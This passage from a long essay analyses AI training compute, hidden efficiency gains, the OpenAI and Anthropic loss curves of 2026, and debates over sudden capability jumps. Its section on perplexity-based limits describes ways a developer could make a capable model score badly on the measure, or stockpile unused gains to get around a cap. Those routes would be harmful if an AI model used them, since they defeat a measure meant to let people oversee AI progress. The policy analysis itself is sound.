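An error of about this size emerged in December 2026. Vladimir Nesov, a forum writer who estimates the compute of closed models from public clues, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish thinks outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

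Nesov revised the guess in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The original guess assumed a model that used 650 billion parameters per token and was trained on 120 tokens for each of those parameters. The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. By the formula 6ND, estimated training compute falls from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of about 4.

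Both versions are consistent with Anthropic's prices. Nesov estimated the model's size from prices and a likely profit margin, assuming the chips ran at 60% to 70% of their maximum speed. If they run at 40%, a model about two-thirds that size would cost roughly as much to serve.

Prices also vary for reasons unrelated to training. DeepSeek charges twice as much for its V4.1-Flash model at peak hours as at other times (Franzen 2026, VentureBeat). In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd takes the roughly fivefold higher price of Anthropic's Mythos as some evidence that the model is about five times larger. That is a reasonable guess, but a company can also charge more when it has no close competitor.

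A model's speed is also a clue to its size, because chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token. But a company can make the same model answer faster by serving fewer users at once. Published weights show exactly how many parameters a model has.

Outsiders cannot tell from these clues how much text the developer used. A model with 50 billion parameters runs at the same speed whether it was trained on 1 trillion tokens or 30 trillion, although the longer training run takes 30 times as much compute. This is why Amodei wrote that outsiders could verify the size of DeepSeek's V3 but could not be completely sure of its reported cost.

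A company's chip purchases limit how much compute it could have used to train a model, so they set a minimum for its efficiency. This minimum is usually far below its actual efficiency, since the company also needs chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute among such uses.

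Benchmark scores don't show what produced a model's performance. Todd lists several possible reasons for the jump in scores that came with Mythos, including an unusually large increase in training compute, a lagging company catching up, and researchers becoming more productive with the help of AI.

Suppose a company finds a tenfold efficiency gain and tells nobody. If frontier training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold, and a tenfold gain equals about 11 months of ordinary progress. A company that uses the whole gain to train a better model will pull ahead by almost a year, though outsiders may attribute its lead to a larger training run. If it instead matches its competitors with a tenth of the compute, they will see nothing unusual.

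Regulators who rely on training compute have the same problem. Anthropic accepted 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though this is also a guess, since it can't see their figures.

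### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost about $6 million. That figure covers only the final run, which used 2.8 million chip-hours at about $2 each. In January 2025, many people compared the $6 million with the billions that American AI companies were spending, which made DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient. Amodei replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, that was 5 times the reported cost of V3.

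The billions also paid for research and for chips that the headline runs did not use, and DeepSeek had such costs too. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. That many chips could supply the V3 run's 2.8 million chip-hours in 56 hours, so nobody could have estimated the size of the run to within a factor of ten from the number of chips alone.

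DeepSeek had made its gain public. It released V3 about a month before Nvidia's shares fell, and its paper gave the cost. The shares fell only after the release of R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3, probably at very low cost. In Amodei's view, R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1. He suspects that R1 attracted so much attention partly because users could see its reasoning, while o1 showed only the final answer.

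Outsiders had no cost for a similar American model to compare with DeepSeek's, and many did not know that costs had been falling for years. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that the people who were surprised "had missed many of the previous steps". If he is right that V3 lay close to the existing trend, the fall in Nvidia's shares reflects how little investors knew of that trend more than the size of DeepSeek's gain. However, outsiders can't check his figure for Sonnet, which he deliberately left vague.

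### Magic's fiftyfold claim

Magic, a startup that wants to build AI systems for programming and AI research, made a much larger claim. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), it announced that it could match the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for around $500,000. Magic was describing its own product, so the details of the comparison matter.

Magic measured loss in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Using bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. A byte has eight bits, so a score of 0.2 means the model could in principle compress the text to a fortieth of its size.

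Magic trained four models, with about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP of compute, and fitted a scaling curve to their losses on several kinds of held-out text. It used the curve to estimate the compute it would need to match each open model's score. On private code, V4 Pro scored 0.202, and Magic's models scored 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. The match is therefore within the range Magic tested, so the fiftyfold figure does not depend on a long extrapolation.

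The figures are also consistent with what is known about V4 Pro. The Decoder reports that it has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and Kili Technology puts its training data at more than 32 trillion tokens. This implies about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. A fiftieth of that is 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to what Magic says it needed, half of GPT-3's compute.

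The multiplier varies widely with the text and with the model that Magic compares itself to:

| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to math problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

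These are the subjects that Magic prioritized. The fiftyfold figure does not apply to lower-priority subjects, such as local news, sports and facts about notable people, which Magic also tested as part of a set of 167 domains. The scale on its chart for them goes down to a multiplier of 0.01, and any multiplier below 1 means that the best open model is more efficient.

The table contains evidence that training data explains part of the gap. V4 Pro and Nemotron are nearly level on private code, but on worked solutions the multiplier is 127 against V4 Pro and only 15 against Nemotron. A general difference in efficiency would not change so much from one text to another. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia trained on more text of this kind. Magic used another company's model, Kimi K3, to write the solutions, so a model that had seen similar AI-written reasoning would predict them well.

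Patel and Han (2026) used benchmarks instead of loss for this reason in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the experiment that crossed seven years of recipes with seven years of data. To guard against the simplest form of the problem, Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data and prepared the test text with different software from what it used for the training text. But a model trained mostly on code and computer science could still have an advantage on code and computer science. Part of Magic's test code was its own, and the rest came from other startups.

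A small advantage of this kind would greatly change the multiplier. Suppose the choice of test code raised V4 Pro's score by 2%, so that a fair score would be 0.198 instead of 0.202. A score of 0.198 is halfway between those of Magic's two largest models, and reaching it would take about three times as much compute, so the multiplier would fall from 48 to about 16.

V4 Pro is also an easy baseline to beat. DeepSeek trained it on about 650 tokens per active parameter, presumably to make it cheap to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law with Epoch AI's constants, a dense model trained at that ratio needs about three times as much compute as one with the best balance of parameters and text needs for the same loss. The excess is probably smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, which needs more text per active parameter. If Magic's models were closer to the best balance, some of the fiftyfold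 gap reflects a deliberate choice by DeepSeek. Both corrections are illustrations rather than measurements, but together they would reduce the multiplier to about 5.

Fireworks, an outside company, checked the open models' scores on Magic's behalf, but this does not verify the scores of Magic's own models. A stronger test would train DeepSeek's recipe on Magic's data, or compare the finished models on programming tasks that neither company chose. Without such a test, the claim is reasonable evidence that Magic needs much less compute to predict the kinds of text it cares about, but weak evidence of a fiftyfold improvement in algorithms.

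Magic describes the gain as the product of tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, although it began with "a few big bets". A 50-fold gain would take 20 changes averaging 1.22x each, or 40 averaging 1.10x. Gains of that size are common, but it would be unusual for so many to combine without overlapping. Magic also found that many ideas from the NanoGPT speedrun did not help its larger models, and that it could remove some standard features without harm.

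The comparison leaves out the leading closed models because their base versions are not available for testing. Magic cites reports that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and claims to be 31 times as efficient as Kimi K2 itself on private code. If both figures were right and comparable, Magic, a startup with far fewer chips, would be about nine times as efficient as Meta, and outsiders could not have found this out.

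### How secrets spread

Some gains spread because their discoverers publish them. Muon went from a public contest into large Chinese models, and DeepSeek described its own methods. In May 2026, Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* reported a method that makes pretraining two to three times as fast. The model reads and predicts groups of neighboring tokens during the first 20% to 40% of training. Each step took as much computation as before, so the method saves computation as well as time. Competitors can now test it with a few training runs.

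Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, which they did at OpenAI before starting Anthropic. They had published the main results, so those were not secret. But people who have built a company's training recipe also remember which experiments failed and which settings worked.

Even without a leak, competitors can learn from a successful product that something is possible. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and hid the model's reasoning from users. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar results by Amodei's account. He says catching up was unusually easy at the time because companies had only begun to scale up this kind of training. Four months is therefore probably near the short end for such a lead.

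Simpler gains also spread faster. The correction to oversized models can be stated in one sentence, and Muon can be written in a few lines of code, so an employee could pass on either in a conversation. A recipe with dozens of small changes is much harder to copy, because no single change looks impressive and some may work only in combination. A model's training data is harder still to copy, because it is too large to memorize and does not appear in the published weights.

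Companies also protect what they know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check how it had reached them.

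A company can hide a gain most completely by not releasing the model that uses it. In early December 2026, Anthropic still had unreleased models dating from August, September and November (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026, but the company did not publish the figures until November.

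Improvements may go unused even longer if no training run is large enough to use them. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. If so, some of the improvements could have existed inside the company for most of that time without affecting any product.

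Outsiders could easily miss a 3- or 4-fold gain in a model they use every day, since an experienced observer's estimate for Opus was wrong by about that much. A tenfold gain could probably stay hidden for a year or more if it consisted of many parts and the company used it to save compute or kept the resulting models to itself. A company selling a model that was clearly ahead would find it much harder to hide a simple tenfold discovery, because competitors would know a better method existed and could hire people who had seen it.

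## What the loss curves published in 2026 show

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published several years of pretraining losses for its models, and Anthropic did the same on 4 December. Outsiders normally have to guess these figures. OpenAI's loss had begun to fall much faster about nine months before the company said so. This makes its disclosure the best available test of whether a large change can stay hidden from outsiders.

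### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki gave the log-perplexity of 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI tested them on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The table shows some of these losses, as 机器之心 reports them, next to scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

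| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | |

The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

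Cotra and Denain, working at METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with 0.07 in the previous three years. With so few models, the ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as 4 to 10.

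How sudden the change looks depends heavily on GPT-4.5. OpenAI had this base model, with a loss of 0.876, in early 2025, then went back to releasing models with higher losses. Loss fell by about 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, and by about 0.07 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This comparison uses only three of the models, so it is no substitute for METR's fit, but it suggests that much of the sevenfold ratio comes from a period when OpenAI was releasing base models weaker than the best one it had built.

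### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and longer tokens. If it split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, equally good predictions would give a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 with the old tokenizer, a difference equal to two years of decline at the slow rate. Without a correction, the decline before 2026 would look too slow and the break too sharp. The change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

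OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Every model predicted the same code, so much of the random error should cancel out when researchers compare the models. Chance is also unlikely to produce a fall in loss that continues through several releases. A more serious problem is that one company's code may not represent text in general.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. According to Ivanov, the objection is that recent models train with more focus on code, so they would improve at predicting code even if they had improved much less at everything else. Raschka also expects some pretraining gains to come from choosing how much code to include in the data.

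Ivanov checked whether this matters for open models by measuring perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training cutoffs. The three measures were strongly correlated, and using one rather than another hardly changed Ivanov's estimate of how fast models improve at a fixed perplexity. This weakens Ord's objection, but OpenAI may have shifted its data toward code more than the developers of open models did. Losses on ordinary prose for the same 13 models would settle the question.

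### What could have made the loss fall faster

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law predicts that the reducible loss will shrink by the same percentage every year, so each year's absolute fall should be smaller than the last. If the measurements are sound, a loss that falls by more each year means that effective compute is growing by a larger factor each year.

How much effective compute grew depends on the scaling exponent and the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code, and outsiders know neither. The table shows the growth in effective compute that would lower the loss from 0.876 (about the value of METR's line in February 2026) to 0.761 (GPT-6.2 Astra's loss). The exponents are the three used earlier for other text, and the irreducible losses are only illustrations.

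| Irreducible loss | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.093 | Exponent 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17-fold | 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.3 | 86-fold | 11-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 1,500-fold | 51-fold | 11-fold |

If frontier training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows about 6-fold in nine months. Three of the nine values are below that, so the published losses do not prove that anything extraordinary happened in 2026. At the other extreme, a 1,500-fold increase would be the largest gain described so far for such a short period.

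The slow progress before 2026 is odd under every combination in the table. For the fitted loss to fall from about 0.94 to 0.88 in three years, effective compute needed to grow only 1.2- to 2.9-fold a year, far below the 12-fold annual growth that the usual estimates imply. This suggests that OpenAI's released base models did not benefit from much of the computing power and research the company had.

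This fits what gw calls the null hypothesis, that once OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. Two years of missed growth would leave room for about 16 times as much compute and recipes 9 times as efficient, a combined 144-fold increase that exceeds every value in the table except the largest. The timing is also plausible. gw estimates that the model Brockman described and GPT-6.2's base model were five or six months apart, while outside estimates of how long the largest training runs take are usually three or four months. OpenAI could have applied the accumulated research and then enlarged its runs in several overlapping steps.

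gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR's analysis should have included it. The hypothesis does make a prediction: once OpenAI has used up the backlog, the loss should fall more slowly again. Continued rapid progress through 2027 would count against it. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as early as that year.

A backlog explains why the gains arrived together, but not how much came from larger runs and how much from better recipes. GPT-4.5 is evidence that a larger model can lower the loss on this test. The public evidence for better algorithms is mostly testimony. Brockman spoke of two years of research, and a METR employee, in a personal comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, called gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the acceleration in AI research and development. Better data could also have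 contributed, and the earlier experiments with published recipes give reason to expect that its share was large, though those experiments were much smaller in scale.

AI-assisted research is the hardest explanation to test. Coding agents had become much more useful by the time the loss began to fall quickly, so the timing fits, but it would fit anything else that changed at OpenAI around then equally well. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal evidence, and found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were still very uncertain about the speedup.

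A break in a company's loss curve could also come from catching up on work it had delayed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the forum writer nostalgebraist raises a similar possibility about public capability scores. OpenAI's progress on these scores became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Some people attributed Anthropic's speedup to coding agents, although nobody had explained OpenAI's that way. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup could not simply be the gains from reinforcement learning, arriving later. The parallel with loss curves is limited to the late catch-up, because reinforcement learning cannot explain a fall in pretraining loss.

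### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's disclosure with losses going back to the first Claude model. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
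| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by an average of about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. But nearly half of that 0.025 is the difference between the unreleased model and Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

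Much of the difference between the companies is in the earlier years. Anthropic's loss fell by 20% in the three years before April 2026, while METR's line for OpenAI fell by only about 7% in the three years before its break. Since then, counting unreleased models, the loss has fallen by 10% in seven months at Anthropic and by about 17% in nine months at OpenAI. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the two sets of test data have different irreducible losses. Still, they support gw's explanation. If a new source of progress, such as AI-assisted research, had caused most of OpenAI's acceleration, Anthropic would probably show a sharper break too, unless it had used that source much less.

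Anthropic's figures also give some evidence about the role of compute. Kaplan attributes the low training compute that McCandlish disclosed to algorithmic progress outpacing growth in compute, which he says has made total training compute a much poorer guide to a model's capability than its loss. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But that ceiling doesn't show how much Anthropic's runs grew, because a company could go from 10²⁵ FLOP to just under 10²⁶, an almost tenfold increase, without exceeding it.

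### Figures that would separate the explanations

A few more numbers from either company would rule out some of these explanations:

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each base model | Whether newer models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, as they would if only the size of the runs had changed |
| Old and new recipes, each trained on old and new data with equal compute | How much of the gain came from recipes and how much from data |
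| Loss per byte on code, prose and other text | Whether a new tokenizer or a greater focus on code produced the break |
| Date on which the company first tested each improvement | Whether the gains came from a backlog or from recent research |

The first of these is the plot Raschka asked for, and a company could produce it from its own records. The second would require new training runs. These could be far smaller than the originals, but they would have to cover several sizes, because some improvements may reach their full effect only with more compute.

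None of these figures would isolate AI's contribution to the research. A company can count the experiments that its AI systems designed or ran, but it can't observe how quickly its staff would have made the same discoveries without AI. Comparing similar projects with and without AI help would be more informative.

### Why capability scores showed no break

Public capability scores did not start rising faster when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Techkoll reports that METR found no corresponding break in either ECI or its own index. The scores in the first table show the same pattern. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months, though the loss fell by only 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose more slowly, by 27 points in 19 months, while the loss fell by 0.141.

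The earlier gains came from training that does not affect pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the acceleration in capability scores roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

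In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested why the recent fall in loss had so little visible effect. Models also differ in how well they use the tokens they produce while working on an answer, and the indexes don't restrict that use. A model can therefore gain many points by reasoning better at length, even if its base model is no better at predicting text. OpenAI's models have combined the two abilities in different proportions over time. If gains from longer reasoning slowed just as pretraining improved, index scores could have kept rising steadily. The note presents a hypothesis, and METR reviewed it less thoroughly than it reviews its reports. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing models limited to short answers, which should make the effect of better pretraining easier to see.

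Ivanov's estimate is the most careful attempt to separate the two kinds of progress, although it covers only open-weight models. The sample is 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for its tokenizer, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that measurement and the release date. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall.

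The date in such a formula stands for everything other than perplexity that improved over time. That includes reinforcement learning, but also distillation from stronger models and closer tuning to benchmarks. The result held up when Ivanov made simple changes to the method. Restricting the sample to one developer's models changed the result more, though it stayed within the error bars. The result should not be treated as a constant, since almost all of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 happened at a fixed loss.

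So a large change in pretraining was not visible in public scores for most of a year, even though millions of people were using the resulting models. Outsiders had some idea of it, since Brockman had described the new model publicly and gw says that OpenAI's earlier trouble with pretraining was common knowledge in the field. But they didn't know how large the change was. They now know how much the loss fell, but still not whether OpenAI's recipes became twice or a hundred times as efficient, because they don't know how much compute the models took.

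### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the losses partly to support a proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Several of the measurement problems above affect whether such limits would work.

Kaplan objects that a model's loss indicates the least it can do rather than the most. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. If Ivanov's result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over exactly, particularly once a cap left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. It is also unclear where to set a limit, since nobody knows the irreducible loss or which capabilities will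 appear at a given level of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's scale each capability would fall.

A developer could also make a capable model look worse than it is. If the model gives even one token of the test text a probability of zero, its log-perplexity is infinite. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick. Other cases are less clear, because developers may have good reasons to change the tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once. 机器之心 summarizes further examples from Kaplan, including changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company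 loses almost nothing by raising it, while lowering a model's benchmark scores usually means selling a worse product.

Larsen and colleagues think third parties could handle most of these problems with a shared test set and technical audits, and they support the proposal despite its gaps. They worry more that, while the limit was in force, companies would keep improving their recipes in small experiments and accumulate gains they hadn't used in a frontier model. A competitor could steal these improvements, or a company that broke the limit could apply them all at once and return to something close to its earlier trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well as the largest runs. If gw is right about OpenAI's two years of delayed pretraining, the steep fall of 2026 is already an example of a company applying improvements it had accumulated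 but not used.

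## Whether a large undiscovered gain could cause a sudden jump

If effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, a 100-fold efficiency gain equals a little under two years of ordinary progress. A developer that found such a gain and applied it within a few months would cause a sudden jump in AI capability. Some researchers expect a much larger jump than that. The argument has four premises:

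1. A gain of 100-fold or more is still undiscovered.
2. Most of it will come from one idea rather than many.
3. The idea will work in the largest training runs soon after its discovery.
4. Its discoverer can use it before competitors learn of it.

The last premise affects only whether one company pulls ahead. If every company learned the idea on the same day, AI would still improve abruptly, but none of them would gain a lead.

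### How much room for improvement is left

Scaling laws describe existing methods, so they can't show how much better an unknown method could be. The main outside evidence is the human brain, which learns differently from any current model.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many operations per second are needed to match the brain's abilities. An estimate that covers both signaling between neurons and learning gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%.

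Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. The largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Brain's computation per second (FLOP) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Largest pretraining run ÷ brain's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 |

The brain could therefore be evidence of an enormous undiscovered gain or of none. The ratio is also a compute-equivalent gain only if the person and the model are equally capable, but they are good at different things. Epoch AI argues that the brain must have important algorithmic advantages, because current AI systems use more compute and far more data than it does and would otherwise be superhuman. This argument is weaker now that AI has overtaken people in some fields, but it still has some force for skills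 that people learn with much less practice than AI systems, such as operating an unfamiliar robot.

Ajeya Cotra used the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP in an earlier forecast of when AI would transform the world. As Steven Byrnes explains in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Cotra multiplied it by a factor centered on 1,000 to allow for machines being less efficient than brains. The result, 10²⁷ FLOP, is only about twice the compute used in the largest current training runs. Removing that inefficiency would give a 1,000-fold gain, but the factor was a guess, and nobody knows whether the inefficiency can be removed.

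The brain also learns language from far fewer words. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Children also learn from sight and touch, but people who are blind from birth learn language well, so visual data can't fully explain the gap. Evolution also equipped children to learn, and the brain's roughly 150 trillion connections may make it larger than any current model. Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, but they use more computation per token. A method that learned from as little language data as a child does might therefore use no less compute overall.

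*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a very large gain. Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm built from about 100 million similar units. The design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and people with essentially the same brains invented farming, science and computers. Nobody yet understands how the algorithm works. Byrnes concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is still undiscovered and that large language models lack it.

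Byrnes guesses that this method could train a human-level AI from scratch with 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4 took, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 25,000 times less than the largest runs use now, and ten H100 chips running at full speed could do it in about three weeks. The same compute spread over 30 years of life is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for signals between neurons. For the guess to be right, either the brain must compute much less than Carlsmith's central estimate or the new method must be much more efficient than the brain. Byrnes bases the guess on opinions about what the brain computes and does not defend it in the post.

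But known methods may already be close to the best possible with current hardware and data. Despite intense research, the Transformer's successors have brought only modest gains in published pretraining recipes. The brain's method may also be a poor fit for existing chips. Neurons work separately, with mostly local connections, while GPUs are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. An algorithm that needed 100 times fewer operations but left most of the chip idle might save little time or money.

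This reply is more convincing for improved versions of the Transformer than for a different kind of learning. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes broadly accepts it but makes an exception for changes of approach. The history of Transformers can't rule out a better alternative, just as the history of LSTMs before 2017 could not have ruled out the Transformer.

### One idea or many

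Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a small group with a few deep insights could build an AI that quickly overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many smaller improvements, spread among many competing developers. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the debate is almost iconic among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits.

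Events since then have not clearly favored either of them. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded copies of human brains, which looks unlikely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain scanning. But building the leading language models took large companies and enormous amounts of compute, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a small group with an insight. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought in 2021 that events had gone even further in his direction than he had predicted, and that general intelligence might need fewer components than he had supposed.

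Yudkowsky's main evidence that a sudden jump is possible is human evolution. In an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he points out that natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, yet the same brains could later design nuclear power plants. Relatively few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, so he infers that a small change to a design can sometimes produce a very wide range of abilities.

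Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or engineering. Chimpanzees are bad at both partly because these skills would not have helped them. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they should find useful abilities earlier and improve them more steadily. This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans, but the jump still shows that designs with such broad abilities exist. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, however, so some of the difference may come from scale rather than design.

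A simple design can take many discoveries to reach. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that researchers took many years to develop that core. The same could be true of a brain-like method. Evolution works in small steps that usually have to be useful on their own, which suggests that each of the brain's main features would bring some benefit without the others. Researchers who copied these features one by one would then see gradual progress. But they might copy them in an unhelpful order and get poor results until they added the last one.

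Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly many years after people could have invented them. The examples in *Foom & Doom 1* include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. None of these came from a field in which companies were already spending billions of dollars on research. Byrnes also points to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, as a case where a simple idea took a long time to find. It confused researchers for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

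Published recipes suggest that a large gain is more likely to come from many ideas than from one. Only the Transformer, itself a combination of several components, has an estimated gain clearly above 100-fold.

### How soon the idea would work at full size

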